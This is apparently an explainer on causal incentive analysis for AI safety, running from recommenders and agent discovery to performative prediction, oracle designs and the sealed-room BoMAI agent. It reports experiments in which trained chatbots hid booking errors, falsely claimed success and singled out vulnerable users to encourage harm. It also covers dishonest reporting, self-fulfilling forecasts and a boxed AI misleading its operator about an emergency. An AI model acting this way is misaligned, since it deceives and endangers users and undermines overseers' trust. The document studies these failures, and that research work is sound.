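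Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the case closest to the recommender, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave the chatbot higher ratings. This creates a path from the advice through the user's action to the rating. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

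In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. Here the causal path from the chatbot's reply to the rating passes through the user's beliefs.

In the remaining two settings, some users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to tell both groups what they wanted to hear, which did not require changing their minds. This is closer to a response incentive on users' existing opinions than to an instrumental control incentive on their future ones.

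Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce this but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

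Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the experiment cannot show how often real users would reward it. It does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users without anyone telling it to manipulate them. The chatbot may merely have learned the quirks of the models playing the users, though *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence against this. In its experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade a larger model also became better at persuading two others that had played no part in training. However, that model was rewarded for persuasion itself, and its targets were still language models.

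### How strong the incentive is

As with response incentives, the graph can show that an instrumental control incentive is possible, but not whether it exists or how strong it is. If polarised users clicked the political post with probability 0.45, the apolitical post would be the best choice and there would be no incentive to influence opinions. At 0.51 the incentive would exist, but the political post would beat the apolitical one by only 0.01. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

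Even with the original numbers, the recommender gains 0.2 by polarising users, because if it could not polarise them, it would show the apolitical post and score 0.5 instead of 0.7. The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 does not measure this gain.

A small average gain can mean serious harm to a few people. Suppose the political post can polarise only 2 per cent of users. If the recommender cannot tell who they are, showing everyone the political post scores 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.406. Showing everyone the apolitical post scores 0.5, so it does that and polarises nobody. If it can identify the vulnerable users, it shows the political post only to them and scores 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.504. The average gain is only 0.004, but the optimal policy now polarises every vulnerable user.

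## A gridworld mouse: checking the diagram against a trained agent

The analysis of the recommender assumed that it chooses posts in order to earn a reward. Modellers often make this kind of assumption without much justification, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, warn that the resulting mistakes can carry over into a safety analysis. They propose an experimental test instead, in which a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

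### The mouse and its mechanisms

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The diagram is D → X → U.

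To test this diagram, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of X, written X̃, is the iciness of the floor. Ũ is the distribution of the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

Changing a variable is different from changing its mechanism. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Picking up the mouse in one round and putting it on the left changes X, and the mouse can't adapt. If the floor is made more slippery in every round, X̃ changes and the mouse can learn a new policy. The table shows the mouse's chance of getting the cheese under different mechanisms.

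| Chance of reaching the chosen side (p) | Chance the cheese is on the right (q) | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

### Recovering the diagram by experiment

The discovery procedure starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms, without labels for decisions or utilities. It has four steps:

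1. Find the arrows between ordinary variables. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. Changing D changes X, and changing X changes U. With X held fixed, changing D does not affect U, so there is no arrow D → U.
2. Find the arrows between mechanisms in the same way. A mouse that goes right on the original floor learns to go left if p falls to 0.25 or q falls to 0.1. This gives the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. Forcing a new policy on the mouse changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.
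3. Find out which variables matter for their own sake. The experimenter disconnects U from X, for example by giving the mouse cheese in half of the rounds wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The arrow Ũ → D̃ survives the equivalent test because U has no effects to disconnect. It disappears if D no longer affects X, which shows that the policy was adapting because of its consequences. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal.
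4. Label the variables. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. D is therefore the decision, U is the utility and X is an ordinary chance node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The first two are that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that they break ties in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, a mouse could switch between equally good policies for no reason, which would create false arrows. The other three are that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, that the experimenter can make any variable an arbitrary deterministic function of its parents, and that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables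 as decisions.

The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out accuracy makes it the utility.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more serious objection, that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we draw the mouse example with the same causal structure but label no variable as a mechanism, the procedure finds no agent. The choice of mechanisms is therefore another modelling assumption, and the experiments cannot check it.

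### Other systems

Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks. It shows that the incentive to polarise users returns when developers train the click model on ordinary click records. In the earlier numerical example, the political post would have a recorded click rate of 0.7 if it polarised everyone and 0.4 if it polarised nobody. The recommender would choose that post only in the first case, so its policy depends on how users' opinions respond to posts. This dependence follows a path from the mechanism of opinions through the mechanism of reward to the policy.

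A click model obtained without this dependence would have the same ordinary diagram, so the design's safety cannot be judged from the diagram alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. For the recommender, that means checking where the click model came from.

The procedure also resolves Christiano's puzzle about learned estimates of reward. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to control the future state. The procedure finds two agents, a critic that adapts to how actions change the state and an actor that adapts to the critic. A coarser diagram that treats them as one agent shows the expected instrumental control incentive on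 the state.

The procedure correctly finds no agents in a simple chain of causes. It fails when a person and a robot share a utility, because it labels them as a single agent. It also fails when agent A's decision affects only agent B's utility and B's decision affects only A's. A can still influence its own utility if B's policy adapts to A's, but the procedure labels A's decision and utility as chance nodes. This matters for outward isolation because the only path from A's decision to A's utility runs through what B learns, and the ordinary diagram doesn't show that path.

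### Acting as if the reward continued

If someone moves the cheese to the left, a mouse with a frozen policy still goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally reserve the term "agent" for the policy together with its training process, which would have produced a different policy if the cheese had been elsewhere. They treat thermostats similarly, since a thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

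In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues nevertheless apply the diagram to the frozen system, which they expect to act as if it were still maximising its training reward. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which judges a description of a system's goals by how well it predicts the system's behaviour. The reward therefore need not correspond to anything physical inside the system. For example, a classifier whose answers could not affect the labels in training will keep acting as if its answers have no effect, even if they do affect the outcome in use.

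The mouse test shows which consequences shape the policy during training, but the "as if" reading is a prediction that the policy will keep serving the same goal afterwards, which can be wrong.

### When behaviour generalises differently

Training may produce a system that pursues something other than the training reward. Suppose the mouse trains on floors of varying iciness and can tell how slippery each one is, while the probability that the cheese is on the right stays at 0.9. A mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the right-hand square make the same choice on every floor. If the cheese is then on the left with probability 0.9 instead, and both mice know this, the cheese-seeker gets it 70 per cent of the time on the original floor. The square-seeker gets it only 30 per cent of the time, though it reaches the right-hand square as reliably as before.

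*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to define this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. The system remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that scores very poorly on the training objective. The paper proves that if the training method may produce any agent that is capable in training, this can happen whenever two goals favour the same policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere.

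Retraining experiments do not rule this out. Moving the cheese during training would produce a mouse that goes left, so the discovery procedure would label the cheese as the utility. That label is correct for the training process, but the original frozen mouse may still seek the square.

The same problem can undermine the recommender's redesign. Suppose training includes only posts that leave opinions unchanged. Actual and predicted clicks then coincide, so a recommender that learns to seek actual clicks is indistinguishable from one that seeks predicted clicks. When the political post becomes available, the first recommender shows it because its actual click rate is 0.7, while the second shows the apolitical post because its predicted click rate is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the political post. The diagram correctly shows that the training reward gives no incentive to polarise users, but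 the first recommender has learned a different goal from the one that reward specifies.

One reply is that the "as if" reading is meant only to predict behaviour, so a modeller can replace the utility node when another goal predicts better. This keeps the diagram usable but requires evidence about the learned goal, which the reward function alone does not provide. Developers can also train under more varied conditions, for example by including posts that do change opinions. This would separate actual from predicted clicks but might leave other goals indistinguishable. A third reply uses a 2025 result by Bellot and colleagues that bounds behaviour in new conditions if the learned goal stays statistically correlated with the training objective. The result does not cover the square-seeking mouse, because the correlation breaks when the cheese moves.

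### The true graph and the agent's model

An agent with the right goal can still choose badly if its beliefs about its environment are wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore distinguishes the objective diagram, which describes the environment, from the subjective diagram, which describes the agent's beliefs about it.

The paper's example is a football referee whose linesmen report whether a player is offside. Their reports are always correct, but the referee believes they have taken bribes. The objective diagram has an arrow from the player's position to the report, so the report is valuable. The referee's subjective diagram lacks this arrow, so he ignores the report.

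An agent can likewise miss a real opportunity to increase its reward or act on an imaginary one. Incentive analysis normally uses the objective diagram, which assumes that the agent has learned the relevant structure. Other arguments depend on the subjective diagram. One is a proof that an agent confined to a sealed room comes to have a harmless world-model.

### What robust agents must have learned

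Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their theorem covers a single decision, such as a prediction, that directly affects the utility but not the environment. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or otherwise transforms a variable in a way that doesn't depend on other variables. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain.

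A simplified version of the mouse example shows how an observer can infer a probability from the mouse's choices. Suppose the mouse stays still and guesses whether the cheese is on the left or the right, scoring 1 if it is correct. The cheese starts on the right with probability q = 0.9, but the observer does not know this. The observer moves the cheese to the left with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone, so the cheese ends up on the right with probability 0.9(1 − λ). An optimal mouse that knows λ switches its guess from right to left when λ passes 4/9, where this probability falls to 0.5. From this switching point, the observer can calculate that q = 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

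For almost all diagrams of this kind, the optimal policies under every such mixture determine the graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies after a change.

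Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anyone who could query the policy under every change to the environment could reconstruct the model, but the agent need not store a separate model or plan with one. The result also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every environment variable, which is demanding. Because the proof takes the utility as given, it does not rule out goal misgeneralisation.

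Later work extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a partial extension in 2025. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue sequences of goals in a finite, fully observed environment where every state is reachable from every other. They offer the agent a choice between incompatible goals, such as making a transition happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. Its choice shows which goal is more achievable, and varying k reveals the transition's probability, P. If the agent handles goals up to depth n with failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

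√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent and about 0.14 for an agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate. Agents trained for long sequences of goals must therefore have learned a good deal about their environment, even if they often fail. But if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, we may be unable to infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy.

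*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence on every goal with good average performance on a specified set of tests, and allows the agent to choose at random. A related result shows that when the agent cannot observe the full state, its memory must distinguish histories that require different predictions. However, the recovered model generally covers only interventions, not counterfactuals, so it may not be enough to establish an instrumental control incentive, which is defined by comparing outcomes under two different decisions in the same run.

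### Honest answers about hidden facts

Even if a system has an accurate model of the world, people may not be able to get it to report what it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. A referee misled by a linesman's mistake can be honest without being truthful. Under assumptions taken from Richens and Everitt, truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding correct answers would also reward honesty.

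Developers cannot always check a system's answers. Suppose a system labels code as correct or faulty, and an engineer's assessment determines its reward. As long as the engineer is always right, the system earns the same reward for reporting its own best guess as for predicting the engineer's verdict. But when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest system calls it faulty, while a system that predicts the engineer's verdict calls it correct.

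The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. It also proves that if the evaluator is perfect during training but would err in some other situation, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgements instead of an honest one. The second result assumes that the training method does not favour some agents over others when all of them are robustly capable in training.

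This rules out a guarantee based only on the system's behaviour, but it does not establish how often training would produce dishonest systems. Real training algorithms may favour some solutions over others, which could make dishonest systems more or less likely. The paper suggests using interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to provide feedback that does not depend on behaviour alone. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of advanced systems.

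### Testing a language model

The blog post *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents the discovery procedure as extra assurance against modelling mistakes. Its examples are worked out on paper, but developers could run a version of the procedure on a language model. In the ticket-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to hide booking errors because users rated it poorly for mentioning them. Researchers could train identical copies of the model with users who penalise, reward or ignore an admitted error, then compare the resulting policies. They could also test whether users' beliefs matter only as a means to better ratings, by making ratings independent of beliefs and varying how easily users accept false claims. If the copies trained this way all behaved alike, beliefs would have mattered only through the ratings.

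Each condition would need several training runs, because two runs under the same conditions can produce different policies. With only one run per condition, that random variation could be mistaken for a causal arrow. Williams and colleagues already carried out part of this design by varying the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, but they did not set out to recover a diagram.

Researchers can test a frozen language model more easily by describing new consequences in its prompt. If its choices change appropriately, it can adapt in a way that the frozen mouse cannot. Varying the stated consequences across many tasks could also help distinguish between possible goals, although a model might respond differently to a description than to the real situation.

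Existing experiments provide more evidence about learned models than about goals. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models even from agents that strongly violated their competence assumptions. The closest language-model evidence in these papers is a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, which Richens and Everitt discuss. Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions outside the training distribution.

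## A published forecast: when the answer changes the outcome

Developers often train forecasters on past events. A forecaster might receive a bank's accounts from some past year and predict whether the bank failed within twelve months. The developers then check the prediction against the historical record, which the forecaster cannot change. Once the forecaster is in use, depositors and investors may act on its answers, and a prediction of failure can start a run on a bank.

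In the training graph, the forecaster sees the accounts (B), which also affect the bank's fate (W). The score (R) depends on the answer (A) and the bank's fate. Publishing the answer adds an arrow from A to W, because the answer can then affect what happens to the bank.

| Setting | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Training on past records | B → A, B → W, A → R, W → R |
| Scoring published forecasts | B → A, B → W, A → R, W → R, **A → W** |

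The first graph has no path from the answer to the bank's fate, so the forecaster can score well only by predicting that fate. The second graph contains the path A → W → R, so the forecaster can have an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate. Everitt and colleagues describe the same change for a system that forecasts share prices. If investors trust its prediction that a company's shares will soon be worthless, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then earns full reward.

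The following numbers are illustrative.

| Forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail", published | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Survive", published | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Fail", unread | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Survive", unread | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If nobody reads the forecast, "survive" is the better answer. If the forecaster publishes its answer and is scored afterwards, "fail" is better because it is correct 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for "survive". This advantage comes entirely from the forecast's effect on the bank. If the forecaster answered "fail" but the bank's fate were what it would have been after "survive", the forecast would be correct only 20 per cent of the time. Among 100 such banks, publishing "fail" instead of "survive" gains 15 correct forecasts and causes 75 extra failures.

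Publication can also make a forecast less accurate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation system that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. So many drivers take that route that it becomes congested. Sometimes people want a forecast to prevent what it predicts, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants this. A forecaster scored on accuracy after publication would lose reward whenever its warning prevented the predicted harm.

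### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to reward useful answers without rewarding influence. Their method is for an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. After the oracle answers, a random event determines whether people read the answer. Usually they do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of 0. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against the actual outcome.

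If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and E is the erasure, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Because the oracle earns a reward only after an erasure, its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For the bank, that is a 0.25 probability of failure. If the oracle has to choose between "fail" and "survive", it chooses "survive".

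In their other 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw a separate graph for each result of the random draw. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so no arrows enter the reward. When nobody reads it, there is no arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the ability to influence the outcome and a reason to do so. The design also requires that there be no information link from the random draw to the answer. If the oracle knew people would read its answer, it would have no reason to be accurate, because it would earn 0 whatever it said.

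A twin network combines the two situations in one graph with two copies of the bank's outcome, W for the actual world and W′ for a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The copies share the accounts B and an exogenous variable, so any hidden weakness in the bank is present in both. The arrows are B → A, B → W, B → W′, A → W, A → R and W′ → R. The forecast still affects the actual bank, but no path leads from W to the score R. The redesigned recommender used the same idea when it earned reward for the clicks of a user whose opinions had not changed.

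Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody saw.

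A published prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn would find this number more useful than the oracle's 6. The 6 is useful to someone who wants to know how the company would do without the publicity.

### Where the oracle's design breaks down

The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions receive no answer. Some of them may have needed an urgent warning. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids withholding answers because erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

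For some questions, what happens when nobody reads the answer is uninformative. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can earn a meaningful score only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. Similarly, if a central bank lends to a struggling bank only after reading a favourable forecast, it makes no loan when the forecast is hidden, so the outcome can't show whether a loan would have saved the bank. Hiding a forecast may also affect the outcome. If depositors expect a forecast every Monday and none appears, they may take the silence as bad news.

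The self-fulfilling prediction can return if regulators ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the second oracle publishes "fail", the bank fails with probability 0.95, so the first oracle's best hidden answer is also "fail". When each oracle is the other's backup and both answer "fail", neither can improve its score by switching to "survive" alone. Two predictions of "survive" would be stable in the same way, but with an accuracy of only 0.8.

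Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle's graph no longer has inward isolation, because another system's decision affects its score. A rival company's published forecast would also break inward isolation, and the oracle's owners might be unable to prevent it. If the two oracles are copies of one network, outward isolation can fail as well, since any change in training alters both. A network that always predicts failure would score 0.95 on its hidden answers, compared with 0.8 for one that always predicts survival. A training method that compares whole networks would select the one that predicts failure.

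Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Because people always read its answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions where publication does not change which answer is best. The bank question does not meet this condition even with two possible answers, because the best answer is "survive" if nobody reads it and "fail" if it is published.

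### Stable and optimal predictors

Outside AI safety, researchers study the same arrow under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it induces:

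PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)].

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data its deployment produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining it on them leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 70 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast above 50 raises that chance by a fifth of a point. Half the coins have the opposite bias, and the forecaster can tell which kind each coin is. The table shows the results for coins that favour heads.

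| Predictor | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast matches the outcome it produces. The optimal forecast, or performative optimum, exaggerates, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration lowers it. An agent that maximises its score after publication seeks this optimum, so it has a reason to steer outcomes. Ordinary retraining instead takes the latest data as given in each round and fits them.

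Retraining can still end at a harmful prediction. In the bank example, 80 per cent of banks survive after the prediction "survive", and 95 per cent fail after "fail". Both predictions are stable because retraining on the results of either one confirms it, but only "fail" is optimal by the accuracy measure. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. The only way to find out that "survive" would save most of the banks is to publish it.

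Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can certify that a model is stable using only the data it induces, but to certify that it is optimal, they have to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would induce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. When the feedback is weak enough, the stable predictor is also close to the optimal one. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. The convergence theorem does not cover the bank example, because the forecaster has only two possible answers and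 cannot move gradually between them.

The basic theory also assumes that the world responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But a more optimistic model this year cannot revive a bank that failed after last year's forecast.

### Frozen models

If a forecaster is trained only on past records and then frozen, it keeps answering "survive" after publication begins, because 75 per cent of similar banks survived when nobody published a forecast. Freezing the model therefore removes the training pressure towards self-fulfilling predictions, provided that no published forecast influenced the records.

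A frozen model can still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so doctors stop treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

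Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 per cent. The usual performance measure, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. After deployment, overall survival falls from 55 to 40 per cent, while AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.71.

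Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can arise without extreme treatment effects. Checking that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, known as checking calibration, does not solve the problem. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes, so it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

### Retraining on influenced outcomes

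Retraining a model can strengthen an error introduced by its deployment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients go without it and die. When the model is retrained on the new records, it predicts a 0 per cent chance of survival. Even if ECMO improves, the records will not show that such patients could now benefit.

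The opposite error can occur when a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, because the warning then looks false in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this using a published model based on health records. As the simulated doctors intervene more often and more effectively, the model's measured performance drops sharply, even though it predicts untreated outcomes as well as before. A hospital might then retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

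A recommender simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how repeated retraining can bias a model that starts out with unbiased estimates of users' interests. Each recommendation changes the probability of a positive outcome by 20 per cent, and the model learns to predict these altered outcomes instead of users' interests. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates of those interests settle at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. Users may keep receiving content that does not interest them because they once clicked on something similar.

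Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic analysis. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction. In the simplest case, the expected outcome is αf* + βh, where f* is the signal and h is the deployed prediction. Suppose that α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so the prediction has nine times the weight of the signal. The signal is 4 minutes of viewing for one video and 6 for another, but the model initially predicts 6 and 4. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after seven rounds the model ranks the videos correctly.

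If β is greater than 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions restores convergence. The model then recovers the correct ranking but not the correct values.

However, this result about rankings assumes that the model influences every item equally. If β is 0.95 for the 4-minute video and remains 0.9 for the other, the predictions converge to 8 and 6 minutes, and the worse video ranks first. Hardt's equations for unequal feedback cover this case. Most of his theorems also assume unlimited data in each round. However, he proves that one form of gradual retraining can converge with a single new example per round.

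*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies retraining with finite samples. A sampling error in one round carries over to the next because it changes the deployed model, which changes the next round's data. In the example of the 26 companies, retraining would pass on 60 per cent of each error. If sampling errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large in every round, a 95 per cent confidence interval that ignores errors carried over from earlier rounds would eventually contain the stable prediction only about 88 per cent of the time.

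Gao and colleagues find substantial shortfalls of this kind in their experiments. One experiment uses a language-model router whose choices determine which responses it later learns from. The others use a synthetic population and a partly simulated school intervention, so none of them measures how often the problem occurs in deployed systems.

### Testing for the extra arrow

Before training a model, developers can test whether predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing outcomes across the groups. Random assignment matters because a competent forecaster predicts failure mainly for weak banks, which would fail more often even if nobody read the forecasts. The test assumes that predictions have the same effect in every case. Otherwise, self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects could cancel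 out.

Their formula gives the number of cases per group at which the expected difference just reaches statistical significance. If a published prediction changed the failure rate only from 20 to 25 per cent, each group would need 536 banks. For the change from 20 to 95 per cent in the original example, four per group would be enough. But publishing "fail" for four randomly chosen banks would lead to an average of 3.8 failures, compared with 0.8 after publishing "survive".

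## A sealed room: isolation by physical design

The oracle's designers kept its reward separate from the effects of its answers by scoring only answers that nobody read. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) propose using physical walls instead. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a theoretical reinforcement learner that could take on any task a person can score. Cohen et al. argue that such an agent would normally try to seize control of whatever determines its reward, and they designed BoMAI so that it would gain nothing by doing so.

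### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining exchange gets a reward of 0. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

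The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator's presence as a safety measure.

Safety depends partly on setting rewards to zero once the door opens. Suppose an episode has ten exchanges. If rewards continued after the door opened, BoMAI could use the first exchange to persuade the operator to leave and arrange for a reward of 1 in each of the other nine. With those rewards set to zero, BoMAI can receive at most 1 in total if the operator leaves after one exchange.

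The rule also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) imagines an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If each exchange normally earns a reward of 0.8, a truthful "yes" that sends the operator to hospital earns 0.8 in total, while a false "no" that keeps the operator in the room earns 8. Cohen accepts that BoMAI suits only tasks the operator can score without leaving.

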